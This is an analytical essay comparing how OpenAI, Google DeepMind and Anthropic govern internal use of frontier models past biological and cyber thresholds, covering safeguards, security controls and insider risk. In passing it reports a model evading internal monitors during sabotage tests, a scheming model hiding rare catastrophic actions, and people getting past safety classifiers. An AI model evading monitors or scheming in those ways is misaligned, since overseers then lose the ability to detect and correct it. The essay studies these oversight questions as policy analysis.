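It is also unclear whether hacking ability alone triggers the requirement. Misalignment safeguards may be required before large-scale internal deployment of every model at High in cyber, or only of those that also have "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The wording of the requirement favours the first reading, because the autonomy condition appears only in OpenAI's remark about bypassed safeguards, which explains the risk.

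Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, noticed the problem at once. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Stein-Perlman concluded that a High cyber model "probably" triggered the safeguards, but that OpenAI might apply them only if the model could also act autonomously. In 2026 the ambiguity led to a public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the need for internal deployment safeguards to both Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. Astra's case therefore doesn't show whether cyber capabilities alone would be enough.

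Misalignment safeguards could also apply to biology models through long-range autonomy, which OpenAI tracks as a "research category", a capability it wants to understand better before setting firm thresholds. OpenAI lists a "potential response" of requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any autonomous model that is High or Critical in any domain. That would cover a biology model that works for long periods on its own. However, this is weak evidence that the biology row has an internal rule, because the response is only potential and OpenAI has put off deciding what it means for internal deployment.

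### What OpenAI would have to show

To meet the misalignment requirement, OpenAI has to deal with every plausible known way in which the model could cause severe harm by itself. It can do so with one or more of five claims:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations and without instructions.
- It reliably understands and follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
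- Human and AI overseers detect harmful actions and stop them.
- The system around the model leaves it without the access it would need.

Some of OpenAI's suggested measures would affect researchers' daily work, such as cutting off an agent's internet access or requiring a person to approve its actions. OpenAI also suggests keeping a record of agents' actions that nobody can edit. Red-teamers could train an agent to be as hostile as possible and see whether the monitors catch it. In a "canary evaluation", they would test whether a model can break simpler, weaker versions of the company's security controls. If it can't, the real controls will probably hold against it.

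Like Anthropic's access rules, these measures leave the purpose of the research alone.

Stein-Perlman thought it much better that OpenAI now considered misalignment during internal deployment, which it had covered in one sentence in 2023. But he pointed out that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and he objected that this phrase would fit any dangerous level of capability. He also doubted that a company can show a model has good values by watching how it behaves, because a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. He was more hopeful about oversight and restricted access, but he expected OpenAI's assessments of them to have serious flaws unless it worked out the details.

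His complaint about assurance still holds, since OpenAI calls its examples illustrative and has not published a threshold for passing. On oversight, OpenAI found in September 2026 that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The tests were deliberately hostile, and Astra behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's other evaluations. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on monitoring alone when using a High or Critical model internally.

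### Security controls on staff

OpenAI writes that it "will require" its security practices for High models, whereas it presents its measures against misuse and misalignment as examples it could consider. The security practices are in an appendix of the framework and apply equally to biology and cyber.

Many of the security controls in the Preparedness Framework are standard practice in a large technology company. OpenAI is to list the ways an attacker could reach its models, including attackers on its own staff, and to build several layers of defence. It encrypts data, separates networks and isolates workloads. Under its "zero trust" principle, a user or device has to prove its identity even when already on the company network. Security staff are on call around the clock, outside auditors check the controls, and OpenAI reviews its suppliers and software libraries.

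Several of the controls apply to employees. They get access only to what their job requires, and OpenAI divides sensitive duties so that no one person holds them all. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication on a company-managed device, and OpenAI records and reviews their access. Several people should approve any change to critical infrastructure. For High models, OpenAI promises strict limits on access and says further approvals "may" be necessary.

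A rule based on job requirements gives access to capabilities researchers as well as safety researchers, because both need the model for their work. It should keep salespeople away from the weights, but it does much less to restrict the training team, and OpenAI sets no limit on that team's size.

The appendix also does not specify which attackers the controls should be able to stop, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind both do. It lists practices instead, and a company can follow all of them well or badly. Stein-Perlman thought it impossible to judge the level of security from such a list. He wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it expected to withstand and to publish the results of attempted break-ins. He also suggested making it very hard even for staff to download the weights.

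OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on how the company meets its legal duties, is somewhat more specific about insiders. It lists staff screening, regular staff training, monitoring for unusual activity inside the company, and sandboxes that block most outgoing connections by default.

### Do vetted employees count as trusted users?

OpenAI uses the term "trust-based access" for the argument that the people with access are trustworthy. A company that could establish that they are trustworthy would not need refusals or filters for them.

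OpenAI wrote the details with customers in mind. It might verify customers' identities, rely on an established business relationship, stop banned users from opening new accounts, and give only trusted customers the strongest capabilities. It could also limit how many requests they make or restrict fine-tuning. For evidence that the approach works, OpenAI suggests releasing the model to gradually larger groups while watching carefully for abuse.

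Employees meet most of these conditions more easily than any customer. The company knows who they are, has interviewed them, owns their computers and can read their logs. An employee who loses access cannot come back under another name. The threat OpenAI describes at High in biology also fits its staff poorly, because it involves many novices gaining the ability to make known weapons, and a few thousand employees add very little to the number of people who might want to. OpenAI could therefore probably satisfy the claim at High, on its own terms, for vetted employees.

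The evidence for such a claim would be weak, however, because a clean record among a few thousand people does little to rule out a rare event. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* people has done something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). If none of 3,000 employees misused a model last year, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean three malicious users among the staff. That number may be tolerable if each could do only limited damage, but one successful biological attack could kill thousands.

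Vetting also tests people only once, usually when they join. Someone might later become angry with the company, run into debt or face threats from a foreign government. Employees are also more dangerous than customers in one respect, because they may have access to a model that does not refuse harmful requests. Transformer gives the example of an insider who removes a model's safety filters and uses it to organise a massive cyberattack. Trust would be a stronger argument if OpenAI combined it with usage monitoring, which it lists as a separate claim, because staff could then check that trusted people were behaving as expected.

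At High, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires deployment safeguards only for external deployment, so OpenAI doesn't have to justify internal use in either domain. The framework assumes that employees can be trusted, and nobody has to write down or test that assumption. At Critical, OpenAI wrote that its approach must withstand malicious actors who are "either internal or external", so it can't rely only on trusting employees.

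### A halt until OpenAI writes a standard

In its table of thresholds, OpenAI says that at Critical it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In a later section on internal use, it says that models that have reached Critical, or that it forecasts will reach it, need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it releases them. These two instructions do not fit together neatly, because a halt would leave no development during which to apply safeguards.

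The two passages make sense as a sequence in which OpenAI halts development, writes the missing standard, puts the safeguards in place and then resumes. The halt alone would be easy to lift, because it lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" a standard, which a company can do in a document. The section on safeguards adds a condition that is harder to meet, because it requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues.

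OpenAI meant to settle this in advance. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not publish an update in time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later, it said that it "will evolve" the framework. By 3 September, it had confirmed that Astra was Critical and released it. At the end of that month, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

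Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had to do so in a hurry, while its researchers were already using the model, Astra. It chose the more permissive reading of its framework and paused only the work with Astra that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI says this is what the framework requires, "safeguards even for internal deployment", and does not mention a general halt.

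OpenAI's account of Astra also gives malicious employees less attention than the 2025 text did. OpenAI divides the danger into malicious actors using the model and misaligned actions by the model, and says that misaligned actions are a concern during internal development as well as after release. It does not say this about malicious actors, although the framework requires protection against malicious actors inside the company.

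### Which internal uses each clause would stop

Applied to the four kinds of internal use, the clauses give these results.

| Internal use | High in biology | High in cyber | Critical in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Continues | Continues | Probably continues, with stronger safeguards |
| Safety research | Continues | Continues | Probably continues, but training the model to be safer is in doubt |
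| Capabilities research and further training | Continues | Continues | Stops for the model itself; unclear for a successor |
| Everyday staff work | Continues | Continues on a small scale; needs misalignment safeguards on a large one | Unclear, but needs additional safeguards |

Everything in the two High columns is subject to the security controls. The cyber column is also based on the assumption that research and testing do not count as large-scale internal deployment. If a training run with thousands of tool-using agents did count, OpenAI would need misalignment safeguards for it too. OpenAI has more recently separated research from internal deployment, which suggests it would not call a training run a deployment, though it has tightened the rules for both.

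The doubts in the Critical column arise mostly because it is unclear what counts as "development". Testing does not change a model, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can order deeper evaluations of models that may be near or past Critical, which would be impossible if all use had to stop. Researchers could presumably also use the model to attack a filter or study how it deceives people. Further reinforcement learning to make the model more capable is clearly development. But reinforcement learning can also make a model more honest or more likely to refuse, and OpenAI does not say whether it would have to stop that too.

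The halt on development seems not to apply to an engineer who uses a Critical model to write ordinary code, because that engineer is not developing the model. But the section on safeguards has "internal use" in its title, so OpenAI evidently did not want such work to continue unprotected. If the engineer is writing training code for the next model, whether the halt applies depends on whether OpenAI stops work on only the Critical model or on all models that are as capable. The rule for forecasts partly closes this gap, because it requires additional safeguards for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and a successor to a Critical model almost certainly will.

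OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in this category when it helps as much as giving each researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At that level, OpenAI requires only security controls. A model could therefore do much of the company's research without triggering misalignment safeguards, unless it had also reached High in cyber. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that deploying such a model internally would trigger them.

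### The 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the framework, dealt more explicitly with research at the Critical level. It defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact" and development as activities that enhance the technology. The limits on deployment therefore did not cover use by employees, and using a finished model for office work counted as neither deployment nor development.

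Before version 2, OpenAI had four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) and scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. It planned to get the second score by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards. Version 2 dropped this method, which OpenAI by then called flawed. Jailbreaks were one problem. Another, for internal research, was that a low score for a model with refusals gives no information about the copy without refusals that a researcher uses.

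The early version of the Preparedness Framework was stricter than version 2 about staff access in one respect. It said that once a model reached high risk, or OpenAI forecast that it would, security "might require" immediately restricting access to a named list of people, with a strict approval process. The restriction could cover secret research methods as well as weights. This was never a firm rule, but version 2 has only the general principle that people should see what their jobs require.

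Version 2 also raised the Critical threshold for biology and lowered it for cybersecurity. Under the 2023 version, a model was Critical in biology if it enabled anyone, even someone with no training, to create a known threat. Version 2 has no such clause, so a model of that kind now counts as High, and OpenAI can continue to develop it under security controls. In cybersecurity, a model previously had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could ever do. It now has to do so in many well-defended critical systems.

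OpenAI worked through a hypothetical case similar to Astra's. In that scenario, the company discovers a better way of prompting its models and calculates that the next one will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when training ends. It stops training that model until safeguards can bring the risk down to High. OpenAI had much less warning with Astra. It announced that the model might be Critical after only a few days of evaluations, when the model was already running inside the company.

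Under the 2023 text, the restriction on developing a model at critical risk "should not preclude safety-enhancing development", and OpenAI would direct its efforts as a company towards solving the safety problem. Work to increase capabilities could continue only if OpenAI could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. Version 2, the 2025 text, contains no exception for safety work. A team that wanted to train a critical model to refuse more dangerous requests, which the 2023 text allowed, would now have to ask whether its work counts as "further development".

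## What does Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allow inside the company?

Google DeepMind staff may use and further train a model that has crossed a biological or cyber threshold, provided the company judges that the model's weights are secure enough. They do not have to wait for refusals, filters or a safety review. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* states explicitly that reducing misuse risk to an acceptable level is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Readers of OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's current policy have to infer much of this.

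That version is still the latest on Google DeepMind's list, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, uses that version's tiers. Version 1.0, from May 2024, was stricter. In it, Google DeepMind proposed to monitor some internal use and to consider a hold on development if safeguards were not ready. Its current rules on misuse include neither measure.

### The biological and cyber thresholds

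Google DeepMind sets one critical capability level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for cyberattacks.

- **CBRN uplift level 1:** the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to add to expected harm "at severe scale".
- **Cyber uplift level 1:** the model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add to expected harm on the same scale.

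"Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives a person, and the company measures it against a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, it would add 100 expected deaths. Readers cannot tell whether that would count as severe, because Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm and does not describe the reference scenarios in the framework.

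Version 2.0, from February 2025, included a cyber threshold that was a little easier for outsiders to check. A model crossed it if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. Google DeepMind replaced that wording in September 2025 with the definitions it still uses. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The new definitions focus on severe harm, but they are harder to test a model against.

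In 2024 Google DeepMind had two biological thresholds, one for models that help a non-expert develop a known threat and another for models that help someone with at least a PhD develop a new one. It merged them into a single CBRN threshold the following year. A model that could help design a new pandemic agent would now fall under the same threshold, and the same internal rules, as one that could help a beginner reproduce a known one. The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, at which development is supposed to halt.

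In version 3.1, the company added a lower tier, called a tracked capability level (TCL), which covers CBRN but not cyber. The exemption for internal use applies at this tier too.

### Security Level 2+ is a recommendation

Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model past a misuse Critical Capability Level (CCL) only if the model meets two conditions, one on deployment safeguards and one on security. Internal use and further development are exempt only from the condition on deployment safeguards, so the security condition applies to everything the company does with the model.

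For both CCLs, the company recommends Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures the company added. These might include a dedicated insider-risk team, background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and a review of training data for signs of tampering. The company also suggests sandboxes for untrusted inputs, exercises that simulate attacks by well-resourced hackers, and continuous searches for intruders.

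Google DeepMind's reason for stopping there on CBRN is that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it, because they have low to medium resources and a serious theft would take something like a cybercrime syndicate. This assumes that the thief would also be the user, but a syndicate could steal the weights and sell them to a group that could never have broken in. Google DeepMind also gave nearly the same reason in September 2025 for recommending plain SL2, so it cannot explain the later increase. The version 3.1 changelog briefly explains the increase by mentioning non-state attackers and insiders.

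On cyber, Google DeepMind concedes that well-resourced states might want the model. It still thinks a higher security level is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a theft. This argument is more plausible for cyber than it would be for biology, where the company itself says some threats are hard to defend against.

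Google DeepMind considers Level 2+ the minimum security that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and says its own security may often be higher. But it does not promise to reach Level 2+ before its researchers continue using a model. It can accept the risk if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate, for instance because the protection matches that of other models with similar capabilities, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Internal use therefore requires some judgement about security, but not a particular level. The company recommends no security level for a CBRN model at the lower tier.

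The company did make the condition firmer in one respect. In version 3.0, it introduced the two requirements with "if, for example", which left open what else might satisfy the condition. It deleted "for example" in version 3.1.

None of the Level 2+ measures restricts the purpose of research, and few would change a researcher's daily work. The higher levels would change it more, but Google DeepMind reserves them for models that speed up or automate AI research. Level 3 may include controls that prevent any single person from accessing the weights on their own, and Level 4 may add measures to isolate the weights. A researcher could therefore have freer access to the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens than to those of a model that speeds up AI research.

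In 2024, Google DeepMind described limits on internal access more concretely, using its own scale. At level 2, people outside the core research team could have unilateral access to the raw model only if they had a business need. Level 3 required hardened workstations with extra logging, and at level 4, generally no human could access the weights. The company never assigned these levels to particular CCLs, and it switched to RAND's scale in version 2.0 of the framework.

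### How the safeguards for internal use disappeared

Google DeepMind's first framework also had a scale for deployment safeguards. At level 2, the company wanted "some protection against inappropriate internal access" to the dangerous capability, such as automated monitoring and logging of large internal deployments. At level 3, where nobody should be able to access the capability, it wanted internal use to be highly restricted and monitored. It called these options illustrative and had not yet decided which level each CCL needed.

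In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced the scale with a single procedure. It said it had based the procedure on the old level 2, and that the procedure would extend naturally to the risks level 3 had covered. The new text omitted the part about internal access. It required the company's governance body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks are acceptably low, only before "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions.

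In version 3.0, the company widened that review to every external deployment. It also exempted "further development" from deployment safeguards, without mentioning internal deployment. Since the requirement was for external deployment "only", staff use was presumably exempt as well, and version 3.1 confirmed that it was.

| Version | Deployment safeguards for internal use past a misuse CCL | If safeguards are not ready |
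|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Monitoring or restriction at the two highest deployment levels | A hold on deployment or development, or additional protocols |
| 2.0, February 2025 | None specified | A response plan "may" include a hold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Not required for further development; internal deployment not mentioned | No hold mentioned; security offered as an example of a condition |
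| 3.1, April 2026 | Not required for internal deployment or further development | No hold mentioned; security is a condition |

Google DeepMind gradually required more before outsiders could use a model and less before its own employees could. In a footnote, it briefly explains that the kinds of deployment that could lead to severe harm depend on the danger. For misuse, it evidently has external deployment in mind.

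Google DeepMind also addresses malicious employees in a paragraph added in version 3.1, where it treats its baseline controls as enough for now. Readers can dispute this assumption because it is written down, whereas OpenAI makes a similar one at its High threshold without stating it.

There is little evidence for assessing Google DeepMind's internal controls. The company does not say how many employees can use a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, or how it tested the controls. Its two examples, background checks and access restrictions, both apply before an employee uses the model. Neither would reveal that someone with a clean record and authorized access was misusing it, though the logging that the company proposed in 2024 might have.

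### Approval before release, but not before internal use

When a model approaches or reaches a misuse CCL, the steps in version 3.1 run roughly in this order.

1. Staff run "early warning evaluations", tests of the specific dangers, and combine the results with other evidence to judge how close the model is to the CCL.
2. If the model has reached an alert threshold, which lies a little below the CCL, the company analyses the risk and prepares a response plan.
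3. Staff build deployment safeguards, try to break them, and assess the risk that remains. For a model that has reached a CCL, they add a safety case.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. External deployment can begin only after it agrees.
5. After release, the company watches for incidents and sends any material change to the safety case back for review.

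The third and fourth steps do not apply to internal use or further training. For these, the company only has to be satisfied with the security of the weights. The Frontier Safety Framework does not specify who makes that judgement, and it requires no separate approval before staff start using the model.

Google DeepMind has to complete its formal assessment of a new frontier model before the first external deployment. It sets no such deadline for the first internal deployment, though it says it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development and at various checkpoints. A model could therefore be in use inside the company for months before anyone formally determined that it had crossed a CCL. The security condition could also take effect late, because it applies only after an assessment has shown that the model is past the threshold.

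Google DeepMind may give a model to a few trusted external testers without the formal assessment, but only if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Internal use doesn't require this approval, no matter how many employees have access.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three councils that might approve a response plan, including its AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level ability.) Version 3.1 adds a governance section but names no specific body in it. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the update overall but found the governance section thin and said the framework still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This criticism applies most strongly to internal use, because a release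 at least leads to published test results.

The framework has one provision for outside disclosure that might cover an unreleased model. If a model past a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities. The company does not limit this to released models, but it also does not firmly commit to sharing the information.

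### What an alert triggers

An alert threshold exists because the company tests models at intervals, and a model can improve between tests. If the company waited for a test to show that a model had reached a CCL, the model might already have been past it for some time.

In 2024 Google DeepMind worked out the size of this safety margin. It aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase would mean a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. It also wanted tests that a model would be sure to trigger before it came within a factor of six of the critical capability level (CCL).

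Together, the two rules prevent a model from passing the CCL unnoticed between tests, as long as the tests are as sensitive as the company hopes and compute is a good guide to the dangerous ability. Suppose a model would reach the CCL at an effective compute of *C*. The warning must then go off before training reaches *C*/6. If a test at *x* produces no warning, *x* must be smaller than *C*/6, so the next test, which comes at 6*x* at the latest, still happens before *C*.

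Later versions have no fixed schedule. In version 3.1, alert thresholds lie "marginally" before the CCL and may be based on expert opinion as well as test scores. This is more flexible and probably sensible, now that models improve in ways that effective compute measures poorly. But it means outsiders can no longer work out how much warning the company expects to get.

Once a model reaches an alert threshold, the company has to assess how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan. Most plans will centre on the usual safeguards. If the model is far from the CCL and the risk is still acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. This may be justified when a test proves too easy, but it also allows the company to respond to a model reaching the threshold by changing the threshold.

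Reaching an alert threshold does not automatically change what staff may do. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift, Google DeepMind tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

Under the earlier versions of the framework, an alert could have led to a pause. Version 1.0 committed Google DeepMind to pause deployment or development if safeguards were not ready in time, or else to add protocols such as more precise tests. This was meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. In version 2.0, a response plan only "may" involve a pause, and both later versions omit that sentence. Version 3.1 still seems to require a pause if the security of the weights is inadequate, because the model would then fail a condition for "further development". But the company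 does not state this explicitly, and its framework has no counterpart to the interim measures in Anthropic's 2025 policy or to Anthropic's promise to delete weights it could not protect.

### The internal rule covers other dangers

Google DeepMind requires approval before some internal deployments, but only when the concern is machine-learning research or misalignment. Two critical capability levels (CCLs) trigger this requirement. The lower one is reached when the company's models have made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The higher one is reached when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

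Google DeepMind introduced the rule in version 3.0 and applied it to "large scale" internal deployments. Flynn and colleagues explained that a model with these abilities might take actions nobody directed, and that the company would probably build it into AI development and deployment. A model used this way can do serious damage without any outside user.

Version 3.1 changed "large scale" to "high-risk" in describing internal deployments. Google DeepMind defines a high-risk internal deployment as one for a use that could enable a severe threat, and its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. The new wording doesn't depend on the size of the deployment, whereas in OpenAI's framework it is unclear how large a deployment must be to count as "large-scale". Google DeepMind's rule could now cover five engineers using one agent to rebuild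 the company's access controls, but probably not thousands of employees using the same model to summarise documents.

Before a high-risk deployment of a model past one of these CCLs, staff have to write a safety case and the governance function has to accept it. Safeguards may include limits on what the model can access, monitoring, audits and training that improves its behaviour. Some safeguards may also target large-scale misuse. The risk assessment covers both internal and external deployment, and can consider misuse as well as misalignment.

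Even here, the rule exempts "further development." It applies when a researcher has the model design its successor, because that is using the model to automate research, but not when the researcher puts the model itself through more reinforcement learning. If the model also writes the code for its own training run, it is hard to say whether that counts as automating research or as further development.

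The rule also has a lower tier, the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. A model reaches this tier when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that the model could seriously undermine human control. Google DeepMind then assesses the misalignment risk periodically, taking high-risk internal deployments into account. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.

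Crossing the CBRN or cyber CCL does not trigger any of this. But a general-purpose model might cross several thresholds at about the same time, and the rule would then apply because of one of the others. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google as saying it could not rule out that this model was approaching both misuse CCLs and the stealth tier.

### What a researcher could do

The table assumes a model that has crossed the CBRN or cyber CCL but none of the thresholds for research or misalignment.

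| Activity | Permitted under version 3.1? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model further | Yes, with adequate security | Stated |
| Everyday staff work | Yes, with adequate security | Stated |
| Capability testing and research on safeguards | Yes, with adequate security | Inferred; the company does not treat them separately |
| Using a model without refusals | Yes, with adequate security | Inferred; refusal training is a deployment safeguard, and internal use needs none |
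| Working without any record of prompts | Apparently | Inferred from silence |
| Continuing when security is inadequate | Apparently not | Inferred from the security condition |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no exception for safety research because it imposes no restriction that such research would need to be exempt from. If a model has passed the CBRN CCL, a researcher testing whether a filter catches dangerous questions about pathogens can run a copy without refusals, collect its answers and try them on the filter. The same researcher could also fine-tune the model to be better at biology, or have it write code for a more capable successor.

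A researcher may not remove a model's safeguards without permission. Version 3.1 of the framework extended the company's security aims from preventing theft of the weights to preventing their "unauthorized modification", which would presumably cover an employee who secretly trained a model to stop refusing requests. The framework would allow an authorised project to do the same thing, and it has no rule about when the company should authorise one.

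A researcher using a model past the cyber CCL has the same freedom, which is the clearest difference from OpenAI's framework. OpenAI treats hacking ability alone as a reason to require misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, whereas Google DeepMind tests separately for the ability to evade oversight. Google DeepMind's approach addresses the danger more directly, but it depends on that separate test. If a model were excellent at finding software flaws but seemed poor at recognising its own situation, the framework would not require approval before it searched Google's internal systems for weaknesses, even though the company gives work on internal security infrastructure as an example of a high-risk deployment.

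Google has used some of this latitude. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google planned to give internal teams Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails so that they could use its full abilities for defence.

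## What have companies kept doing internally with models past a biological or cyber threshold?

No company has announced that it stopped its own research because a model crossed a biological threshold, or a cyber threshold below OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have strengthened the safeguards between such models and outside users, and Anthropic has also made it harder for staff to access the weights. The companies disclose much less about how their employees kept using these models. They mention some uses in passing, and other uses are likely but not mentioned.

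### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it did not know whether the model had crossed CBRN-3, its lower weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks on acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

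Obsolete objected that Anthropic had once promised more preparation than this. In 2023, the company committed to defining the thresholds for the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. If the promise had still applied, it could have delayed the training of Opus 4 as well as its release.

Anthropic's main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block any that could help with a biological weapon. The company had tested an earlier set, trained on chemical weapons, in a public challenge with eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours each.

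The documented changes for employees concern the model weights. Anthropic implemented the approval procedure for direct access that it had outlined in October 2024 and began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a slow enough connection would give security staff time to notice someone stealing them, though Anthropic called its first limits preliminary. Researchers who only send prompts to the model do not need direct access to the weights, so these controls probably did not affect most research.

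Anthropic also kept training new models, which version 2.2 of its policy allowed as long as the weights were secure. By February 2026 it had launched Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to its policy page. Staff very likely used Opus 4 for everyday work before its release, since the company's engineers rely heavily on Claude. But Anthropic does not say in its ASL-3 reports when staff first got the model or how they used it.

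### Who works without the classifiers?

Anthropic exempts some outside users from certain classifier actions. An organisation can qualify if it has an established relationship with the company, a legitimate need that the classifiers would block, basic security measures and a record of following the usage policy. Anthropic vets these users by hand, continues to monitor them and can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

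Anthropic appears not to have published matching terms for its own employees. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considers seven ways a malicious person might get sustained help with a weapon. Three involve jailbreaks, two involve stolen weights, and the other two involve exploiting a trusted customer's exemption and asking a series of harmless-looking questions. None involves an employee who already has an unfiltered copy of the model. The published report is redacted, so Anthropic may have analysed that case privately.

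Anthropic documents one internal use of models without refusals, in safety research. To find out how much information a jailbreak extracts, its researchers compared answers from successful jailbreaks with those of a helpful-only model and scored both for relevant detail. The helpful-only model scored higher on seven of the eight questions. On the sixth question, it averaged 9.6 points against 6.0 for the jailbreaks. Someone at the company therefore had to collect unrestricted answers about chemical weapons to measure the filter. Staff almost certainly ran Opus 4 without refusals too, because the policy required them to test versions without harmlessness training. These tests do not prove it, however, because they involved earlier classifiers and Anthropic does not specify which model gave the unrestricted answers.

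The largest known use without the classifiers was a mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Companies use such platforms to have people converse with a model and judge its answers, then train the model on those judgements. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each. Under Anthropic's own threat model, a novice would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make progress on a weapon, so the average contractor had far more access than that.

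Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to the investor service Webull, the company had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because it depends on how well Anthropic could search that many conversations afterwards. The gap lasted eleven months even though Anthropic had also planned, in May 2025, to list the places where it deployed its models and check that it could still run the classifiers in each.

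This episode is also some of the best evidence that models under ASL-3 stayed in use for training work. Anthropic reported it as a failure to apply required safeguards, so it evidently thought the filters should have applied to contractors. It is not clear from the disclosure whether Anthropic expects the same for employees.

### Biology at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In June 2025, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its upcoming models would reach the High threshold in biology, which its current model, o3, had not reached. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, and treated it as its first High model in biology. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was being cautious, as it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

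OpenAI had promised not to release a High model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It said this could mean delaying a launch, limiting who could use the model or turning off some features. The safeguards it described were mostly for customer use: training the model to withhold detailed laboratory instructions, monitoring every product that used a frontier model, having people review suspicious accounts, and pairing biology experts with jailbreaking experts to attack the whole system. The only measures that would affect staff were for securing the weights, and included access controls and an insider-threat detection programme. OpenAI did not mention any limit on training a High model or using it internally.

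OpenAI certainly used its models internally to some extent before the finding, because it runs its biological tests while a model is still in training. It also kept developing new models afterwards. In August 2025 it released GPT-5 with filters against help with bioweapons, which Anthropic later described as similar to its own. OpenAI's engineers probably used these models for everyday work too, but the company did not describe that use when it announced the biological safeguards.

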